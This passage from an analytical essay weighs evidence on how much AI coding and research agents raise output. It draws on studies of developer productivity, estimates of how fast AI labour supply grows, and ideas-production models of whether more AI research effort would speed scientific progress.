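Company records avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

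AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. If every pull request represented the same amount of work, AI would be supplying the work of 46 extra developers for every hundred. Two stricter methods give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate a benefit that grows as developers gain experience with the tools.

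From July 2025 to April 2026, monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The added spending comes to roughly $45 per additional pull request, the price of 18 minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come simply from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

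But the $45 leaves out other AI tools and the cost of review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped partly by having people check less. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not obviously drop, but this is weak evidence about problems that take longer to appear, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain.

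### From code to finished software

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

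| Output | Change after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Each developer has gained the equivalent of 16 colleagues when output is measured in lines of code, but less than a third of a colleague when it is measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. In the simple CES formula with equal weights, that elasticity would limit the total gain to 26%, however much code AI wrote. Their own model has several stages, so its limit may differ.

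Counting releases could understate the gain if each one now contains more improvements. But app store data show no sign of a large hidden benefit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces since mid-2025, although one changed little. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. People may take time to discover good apps, or the additional apps may not be very good. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where even a small program can be valuable.

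Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much extra research the increase in code represents (Kwa 2026), though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only that half. With an elasticity of one between code and other work, eight times as much code raises a researcher's output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This factor barely changes with the elasticity, from 2.75 at 0.5 to 2.91 at 2. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become more than twenty times faster, which would free a lot of time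 for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers would shift most of their time to coding, and a speed-up of less than five times would explain the same amount of code.

The more serious problem is that the new code may be worth less per line than the old. METR's first trial suggests that developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although the uncertainty is wide. Correcting for this, and for AI helping most on less important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write tools they hardly need because doing so has become easy. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which would mean that AI adds the work of 1.5 researchers for each one Anthropic employs.

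Kwa's argument also rules out an elasticity much below 0.5, which seems to conflict with the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found. However, Kwa's figure describes how researchers divide their time, while the other describes the stages of releasing software. Still, if Anthropic's true value were as low as 0.25, the eightfold increase would be very hard to explain unless much of the new code were padding. This labour may not speed up AI progress, because research also needs computing power.

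### Comparing whole projects

Rewriting an existing program in another language allows a more direct comparison, because people and agents would be building the same product. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

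If that team had five people, the job would have taken five to ten person-years and cost $1.6 to $3.1 million at $150 an hour. The engineer's three and a half months would cost about $90,000 at the same rate. With the AI bill included, the rewrite was 7 to 15 times cheaper than using the five-person team, not counting the supporting team's time.

The two cases show that one engineer with agents can now do some jobs that used to need a team, but they provide little information about the average job. Rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and existing tests can catch many of the mistakes. Engineers are also more likely to publicise a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned. GitHub might never have paid a team millions of dollars to do the project by hand. He and colleagues also found much smaller gains in older code (12%, not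 statistically significant) than in repositories created since 2022 (44%).

Anthropic had both human researchers and Claude agents work on the problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using $18,000 of computing.

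The agents used 100 agent-workdays, compared with roughly ten human workdays, so they closed about four times as much of the gap in ten times the working time. This does not mean that an agent-workday was worth 40% of a human one, because the last part of the gap may have been much harder to close than the first, and the two researchers might never have reached 97% by continuing for another month. People also chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

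### Can models choose what to research?

Agents still depend on people to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models make this kind of judgement, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark keeps only the judgements they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choices 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), while human researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, and two of them scored near chance and one below it.

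With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The rerun provides no evidence that newer models are better at this. The test also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred projects would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

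Anthropic has more encouraging results for smaller decisions. It had various models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, a score above 50% does not show that the model has better judgement overall. The improvement between models is more informative, although it relies on Claude as the judge.

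Models may be getting better at directing an investigation that someone else has chosen, while remaining poor at choosing one themselves. Choosing the wrong investigation wastes much more labour than directing a worthwhile one badly. Ten agents that run nonstop for a week on an experiment not worth doing waste the equivalent of 210 eight-hour workdays.

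## How fast is the supply of AI labour growing?

In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the number of AI workers the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied the growth in computing hardware available for inference (about 2.5-fold a year) by the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability (about tenfold a year). The estimate assumes that every gain goes into running more copies at the same ability.

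The tenfold figure comes mainly from prices. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in late 2022, initially cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use a rough rule that doubling the effective computation used in training halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. Each year, developers were using 4.5 times as much computation and getting three times as much out of each unit, so effective computation was growing about 13-fold a year.

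The estimate rises to 75-fold if it includes improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools or to reason before answering. Anthropic informally estimated that these add a further factor of three a year. But many of them make the model reason at greater length, which uses more hardware per task, so fewer copies can run at once. The price of a fixed test score also already reflects whatever these techniques did for small, cheap models, so the 75-fold figure probably counts some gains twice.

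MacAskill and Moorhouse give a better reason to think 25 is too low. Developers will presumably run smarter models or let each copy think for longer, instead of running more copies, when that is more productive. In some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, despite modest differences in brain size and education. This suggests that research output could grow faster than a headcount that holds ability fixed, but nobody has a good estimate of how much faster.

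### Is AI labour growing 500 times faster than human labour?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. They put the growth of human research effort at about 4% a year, and a 25-fold increase is a rise of 2,400%, which is 600 times as large.

The trouble with this ratio is that it depends on the length of the period. The same two trends give rises of 31% and 0.33% over a month, a ratio of 94. Over two years they give 62,400% and 8.2%, a ratio of more than 7,600. Continuous growth rates, which are the logarithms of the annual factors, avoid the problem:

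ln 25 ÷ ln 1.04 = 3.22 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 82.

At these rates, AI labour doubles every 11 weeks and human research effort every 18 years, so AI labour doubles about 82 times in the time human effort doubles once.

The choice of growth rate affects how much AI progress could slow before the argument fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, much faster than the 4% a year at which human research effort is growing. But a hundredth of the continuous rate is only 3.3% a year, which is slower.

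Their main point holds with either ratio. Suppose AI systems supply 1% of all research effort and their labour simply adds to that of people. One year of 25-fold growth in AI labour would raise the total by 28%, instead of the 4% that people alone would add. If AI systems already supplied half, the total would grow 13-fold, or threefold if AI labour grew only fivefold. The ratio is much lower for AI companies, whose human workforce is also growing quickly. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, which would reduce the ratio from 82 to about 4.

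### How much more can the chips do?

The hardware half of the 2025 calculation has held up well. Li found that the raw computing power of all AI chips sold to date, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. This is slower than the earlier rate, which Epoch AI had put at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 for total computing capacity.

The slowdown follows from slower growth in chip sales. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth in total computing power responds with a delay. If a company buys 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units of computing power in four successive years, its total grows sevenfold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold, gradually approaching the 2.5-fold growth of its purchases. Sales growth may have slowed further,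 but Epoch AI says the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Raw computing power misses part of the growth in what the chips can do for agents, which is why Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index. An Epoch AI calculation from May, for the open model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, shows when memory is the limit. Reading the model's 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. For an answer of 1,000 tokens to a request of 8,000, this comes to

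memory time = 868 + 0.5 × users (milliseconds)

calculation time = 1.5 × users (milliseconds).

The rack can read memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. Reading memory is slower up to about 870 users, and calculation is slower above that. A rack of the newer GB300 chips calculates 50% faster and holds 54% more data, but reads its memory no faster, so the improvement depends on the workload. Memory is especially important for the long cached texts in the index's standard workload.

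By this index, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* attributes most of the growth to Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips, which provide 73% of total inference capacity but only 50% of raw computing power.

That rate is unlikely to last. The GB300 was eight times better than the H200, an unusually large gain, and its successor, the VR200, is only about 2.2 times better than the GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in total capacity should slow towards that figure. The 4.6-fold estimate may also be too high, because the GB300 fell short in the test with Kimi K3. A shortfall of half across all chips would not change the growth rate, but if it affected only the Blackwell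 Ultra chips, which make up 47% of total capacity, capacity would have grown about 3.5-fold.

### Why better hardware can count twice

The price of AI work has also fallen faster than the 2025 calculation assumed. *The plunging price of thought*, a September study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, tracked the cost of fixed levels of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

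Updating the estimate by multiplying 4.6 by 13, which gives 60-fold growth, would count improvements in chips twice. Those improvements are already in the 4.6, and they are also part of the reason AI work has become cheaper. Suppose a company spends the same amount on chips two years running, the second year's chips are twice as good, and the models do not change. The company can do twice as much work in the second year, and its cost per task halves. Multiplying the two gains would give a fourfold increase in work, which is double the actual increase.

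The solution is to start from spending instead of capacity:

growth in AI labour = growth in spending × fall in the price of a fixed task.

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending on chips grows 2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7-fold. Multiplying by 13 gives 22-fold growth in AI labour. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for that second figure, 1.36 to 1.66, the result ranges only from 20-fold to 24-fold. This method also doesn't require choosing between raw computing power and the new index, because better chips affect the result only through the price.

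The original 25-fold estimate has the same flaw, since its tenfold efficiency gain comes from prices. Dividing out the hardware improvement lowers the estimate to about 17-fold. The original 25-fold figure is close to the updated one only because prices have since fallen faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed.

Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits, which doesn't increase the work the chips can do. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running a whole benchmark, including all the tokens a model uses to reason. Among the models that offered the best performance for their cost, the price of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.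 For open-weight models, which have little mark-up because anyone can run them, the yearly falls were 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms.

AI labour grows only about eightfold a year when calculated from the open-weight figures. A third approach multiplies growth in raw computing power by growth in software efficiency alone. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a central figure of about 2.5-fold a year, which gives 6.5-fold annual growth in AI labour. The four estimates disagree widely, and three measure the efficiency of training models rather than running them.

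| Calculation | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware × efficiency, 2025 (2.5 × 10) | 25-fold | 2.6 months | Counts some hardware gains twice |
| The same, with post-training gains (× 3) | 75-fold | 1.9 months | Some of these gains use more hardware per task |
| Agent capacity × fall in price (4.6 × 13) | 60-fold | 2.0 months | Counts hardware gains twice |
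| Chip spending × fall in price (1.7 × 13) | 22-fold | 2.7 months | Includes any fall in profit margins |
| Chip spending × fall in open-weight price (1.7 × 4.6) | 8-fold | 4.1 months | Short period, two benchmarks |
| Raw computing power × software efficiency (2.6 × 2.5) | 6.5-fold | 4.4 months | Relies mostly on training efficiency |

A growth factor of roughly 6 to 22 seems reasonable at fixed ability. Even a factor of 6 implies a continuous growth rate more than 45 times that of human research effort.

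### Cheaper copies or better ones

All of these figures assume that buyers keep using models of the same ability, and most do not. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell, while the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

Suppose a company raises its AI budget from $1 million to $1.7 million. If it keeps using models of last year's ability, it can buy about 22 times as much work as before. If it moves to the best new model and each task costs three times as much, it can buy only 57% as many tasks as before, or 9% if each task costs 18 times as much. The number of frontier-level AI workers can therefore shrink while the supply of AI labour at any fixed level of ability grows rapidly.

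A company that chooses the better model presumably values it more than having 22 times as much of the old kind of work. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that a headcount at fixed ability understates progress. But the choice may only mean that the company had no use for that much of the old work, in which case the extra capacity was never worth much.

The growth rate also depends on which level of ability is fixed. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of achieving a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. With spending growing 1.7-fold a year, the labour supply would grow about 53-fold a year at the highest level and about threefold at the lowest. The cost of a new ability apparently falls very quickly at first and more slowly later, so projecting the early rate over a decade would greatly overstate the number of copies.

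### Can the growth continue?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected growth to slow somewhat. They projected that, if AI systems did not speed up AI research, growth would average about 12-fold a year over the following decade, as training runs approached limits on power and algorithms improved more slowly. However, they assumed that inference hardware would keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 10,000-fold over the decade.

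Ten years at that rate would need an enormous amount of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts. If it starts at 20 gigawatts and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, a decade of 2.5-fold annual growth would bring the total to about 6,600 gigawatts, nearly twice the world's average electricity use today. A few more years at the current rate are plausible, but a full decade would require much faster gains in energy efficiency or a vast expansion of the power supply.

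Memory and packaging could slow growth sooner. The four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. These companies can no longer get much more of either by outbidding other buyers, so further growth depends on suppliers building new factories. There is no clear sign yet that these limits have stopped growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

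Money may be a tighter constraint. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then require borrowing, new investors or much higher revenue. US investment in AI data centres and their equipment was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. If it grew as fast as chip spending while GDP stayed the same, it would pass 6% in three years and 18% in five.

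Demand did not seem to be limiting the growth of AI labour in May, when Epoch AI compared demand with supply. The number of tokens processed by Google and other providers had been growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could generate with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expected a shortage that would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Use can grow faster than hardware for a while if developers serve smaller models or put idle chips to work, though the supply of idle chips is limited.

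OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold annually. OpenAI can move chips to its researchers from other work, but only as long as there is other work it is willing to cut.

### What happens when the tasks run out?

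Extra copies of a model add labour only while there is more work that the model can do. Tadepalli's model of AI research, in which the tasks left to people eventually hold back the total, shows how quickly the benefit can fade. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and AI labour equals human labour. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, his central value. If AI labour then grows 25-fold a year at fixed ability, research output changes as follows, in multiples of what people would produce alone:

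| | AI labour, relative to human | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2.0 |
| After one year | 25 | 4.9 |
| After two years | 625 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited AI labour | – | 5.9 |

Output more than doubles in the first year, rises 18% in the second, and can grow very little after that. A forecaster who added AI and human labour together would predict an output of 626 after two years instead of 5.8.

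Better models change this by automating more of the tasks. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. One doubling would raise the automated share in this example from 50% to 80%, and research output after two years from 5.8 to 49. The estimate assumes that task length determines whether AI can do a piece of research. If models also struggle with short tasks that require judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run, the automated share will rise more slowly and more of the extra copies will go unused.

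## Would more AI labour make science advance faster?

Economists relate research effort to technological progress with an equation called an ideas production function. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, doubling the amount of research doubles the rate of economic growth. Charles Jones (1995) argued that history does not fit this prediction. As *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains, the number of researchers had risen greatly over the previous century, but growth had not sped up. Jones changed the model so that an economy needs a growing supply of researchers to keep progressing at the same pace. Long-run growth then depends on population growth, unless something other than people can do research.

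*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this form of the equation:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the amount it rises each year, so Ȧ/A is the rate of progress. S is research effort, from people or AI systems, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each 1% improvement in technology lowers the rate of progress from the same effort by about β percent. If effort grows at a constant rate g, the rate of progress settles at λg/β, where the growth in effort just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

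### How much harder are ideas getting?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since 1930, while the rate of progress has stayed roughly constant. If adding researchers doesn't lead to duplicated work, this implies a β of 3.1.

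These estimates count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates. That could overstate the growth in effort, because the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) therefore repeats the calculation with wages that rise one percentage point faster each year. This lowers β for the whole economy to 2.5. Research productivity still falls in every case studied except one measure of cotton yields, for which it rises.

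With the adjusted wages, research productivity fell by 5.8% a year for chips and 4.1% a year for the whole economy. Yet β is only 0.2 for chips, because chip density doubled about every two years, or grew roughly 35% a year, so each percentage point of progress added little difficulty. In the model, research effort growing 4% a year would sustain progress of about 20% a year in chip density but only 1.6% a year in the whole economy. Part of this gap comes from the choice of unit, since doubling a chip's density doesn't double its value to its user. Still, the same rise in research effort could have very different effects in different fields.

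### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the equation to argue that AI labour will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within ten years. Their argument has six steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows much faster, about 25-fold a year by their estimate.
3. AI systems will probably match the total research effort of humans within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.
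4. AI research effort then keeps growing for another decade. In their conservative scenario it grows fivefold a year, or 10 million-fold in total. In their aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold.
5. A century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise at least 600-fold.
6. Shortages of equipment and slow experiments might raise that requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still far below 10 million.

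The conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI systems do not speed up their own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would still deliver more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation with their parameters gives 280 to 300 years, depending on whether total effort starts at the human level or at twice that level. The scenario does not require most AI systems to work on research. If the share that does is fixed, a smaller share delays when AI effort matches human effort but does not change how fast AI effort grows afterwards.

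The third step is less certain than the arithmetic. It relies partly on benchmark results, and models that do well on benchmarks have so far barely beaten chance at choosing between research proposals. If people still have to choose the projects, AI labour does not replace human research effort in the way the equation requires.

The fifth step is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that duplication carries no penalty and β is 3.1, so that effort growing 4% a year yields progress of 1.3% a year. Progress ten times as fast, 13% a year, requires ten times as much effort at the start. After ten years at that rate, technology is e^1.3 ≈ 3.7 times as advanced, and ideas are 3.7^3.1 ≈ 56 times as hard to find. Effort therefore has to keep growing at a continuous rate of about 40% a year to offset this. In total it rises

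10 × 56 = 560 times.

The factor of 56 is almost exactly how much research effort would grow over an ordinary century at 4% a year. A century's worth of progress makes ideas harder to find by the same amount, however quickly that progress happens. The result therefore depends little on the exact value of β, as long as the model fits the historical record.

Duplication matters far more. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, the initial jump has to be 100-fold. Fitting the model to the same history lowers β to 1.55, because duplication now explains part of the past fall in research productivity. Effort still has to grow 56-fold after the jump, so the total is 5,600. An overnight jump is unrealistic, so the last column shows the total if effort grows at a steady rate instead and delivers the same century of progress:

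| Progress when effort doubles | Initial jump | Total after ten years | Total with steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles (λ = 1) | 10-fold | 560-fold | 940-fold (2.0-fold a year) |
| Rises 68% (λ = 0.75) | 22-fold | 1,200-fold | 2,800-fold (2.2-fold a year) |
| Rises 41% (λ = 0.5) | 100-fold | 5,600-fold | 27,500-fold (2.8-fold a year) |

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume λ = 0.75, but get about 620 instead of 1,200 because they compound the 40% growth annually rather than continuously. The mistake hardly affects their argument. Even 27,500 is a small fraction of 10 million, and AI labour growing fivefold a year, as in the conservative scenario, would pass 27,500 in less than six and a half years.

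A more serious weakness is that all these figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Economists estimated the exponents from a period when research effort grew about 20-fold, and the argument applies them to a 10 million-fold increase. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which progress rises with the logarithm of effort. It matches their main model for small increases in effort, but a tenfold speed-up takes about 160,000 times as much effort instead of 22 times. A 10 million-fold increase makes progress only 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case no longer seems clear under this model.

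### Can research be divided among millions of workers?

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the logarithmic model to the economist Phil Trammell, who has since developed the objection further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that a second identical factory makes as many goods as the first, but a second copy of a research paper is nearly worthless. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must come after others.

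The standard equation already includes diminishing returns through λ, but it has no ceiling. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory could make progress a million times faster by hiring a trillion times as many researchers. Trammell adds a second input, called parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps people or AI agents work on a problem at the same time. Examples include accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of agents. The amount of research that counts is then whichever is smaller:

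effective research = min(research effort, the amount that current technology can coordinate).

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and its tools allow at most 50,000 to work together. Adding up to 49,000 AI researchers would speed the field up, but any more would add nothing until the tools improved. In the worked example without duplication, this limit on coordination would have to rise to at least 560 times the present research effort by the end of the decade.

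Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually limited research more than a lack of coordination has. If so, we can learn little from historical data about where the coordination limit is, because research has rarely reached it. The objection is then hard to dismiss using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, but there is also little direct evidence for it.

After AI systems take over research, the pace of progress depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard model still holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, progress may be permanently faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell does not claim to know which case is most likely.

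This argument has several replies, some of which Trammell accepts. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. AI researchers could also become more capable instead of more numerous. A faster model can shorten a chain of reasoning that more copies could not, though it can't make an experiment finish sooner.

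Another reply is that past data exaggerate the penalty for adding researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent penalty to a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. Copies of a model do not get worse as their number rises, so λ for AI systems might be closer to one. But copies share the same biases, which could make them duplicate one another's work more than people do. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually make models more varied than any human team, although today's models are much less varied.

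The ceiling also matters less for science as a whole than for a single project. A million agents could work on 10,000 different problems in groups of a hundred, without coordination across the full million. The objection is therefore strongest for fields where most effort goes into a few closely connected problems.

*From AGI to ASI (2026)* argues that it is a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would have a negligible effect. This is right, but Trammell does not make that assumption, and also expects automation to greatly speed up innovation in many fields. The disagreement is about whether a tenfold speed-up could last ten years, which experiments could help settle. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem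 before they start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination software raises that number.

### Experiments, equipment and waiting

Research also needs laboratories, materials, test subjects and time, which AI labour does not supply directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a second version of their model, in which research effort is

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3,

where C is cognitive labour and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from US data showing that labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If P does not grow at all, the 1,200-fold requirement for λ = 0.75 becomes about 25,000-fold, which is still far below 10 million.

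This formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, because its elasticity of substitution is exactly one. With an elasticity below one, unlimited cognitive labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The table applies the CES formula with the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

| Elasticity between thinking and physical inputs | Most that AI labour alone can raise research effort | Growth in physical inputs needed for a century in a decade |
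|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | None |
| 0.8 | 123-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 360-fold |

The last column assumes unlimited AI labour and λ = 0.75. Expanding the world's laboratories tenfold in ten years would be very ambitious but imaginable, whereas expanding them 360-fold would require transforming the physical economy first. The case for a century of progress in a decade therefore depends at least as much on this elasticity, which MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate, as on how fast AI labour grows.

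In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. In this model, making research machines 1% better initially speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by their share of research spending. If AI and all other machines account for 30% of a laboratory's budget, the gain is 0.3%. That share falls as the machines improve, because the laboratory spends proportionally more on tasks that only people can do. A much more intelligent AI system may therefore do little for a field unless it also takes over more of the tasks.

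Money can move between tasks, but elapsed time often can't. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including two years of reading, design and analysis. Making those two years of work 100 times as fast brings the drug to patients in just over eight years, which is only 1.25 times as fast. If 95% of the time spent proving a theorem is thinking, the same improvement makes the proof 17 times as fast.

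According to Benjamin Jones, researchers trying to treat a cancer spend the remaining years of drug development identifying the mutation behind it, working out the structure and activity of the relevant protein, finding a compound that disrupts the protein without serious side effects, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold's predictions replace a huge amount of laboratory work on protein structure, but they lack some of the details drug developers need about how proteins bind to other molecules, and they don't shorten clinical trials.

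In drug development too, a large increase in research effort led to a much smaller increase in new drugs. Bloom and colleagues found that the pharmaceutical industry's research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but approvals per unit of effort fell to a fifth of their earlier level. The number of new drugs approved each year therefore rose only about 1.8-fold. They note that counting approvals ignores how important each drug is, and mention evidence that companies increasingly repeat research that has already failed at other companies.

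AI could help with that problem even if trials take just as long. If better design raised the share of drug candidates that succeed in trials from 10% to 20%, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs. This is a version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's best reply on physical limits, which is that when experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it becomes worth putting enormous amounts of thought into choosing and analysing each experiment. AI systems could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people and eventually robots to run more experiments in parallel.

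Their other main reply is that slow fields need not hold back the average. Even with no progress in medicine, fast progress in mathematics, computer science and similar fields could add up to a century's worth. This is less convincing because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, so the fastest fields may count for less and less. Most people would also be disappointed by a century of progress that left out medicine.

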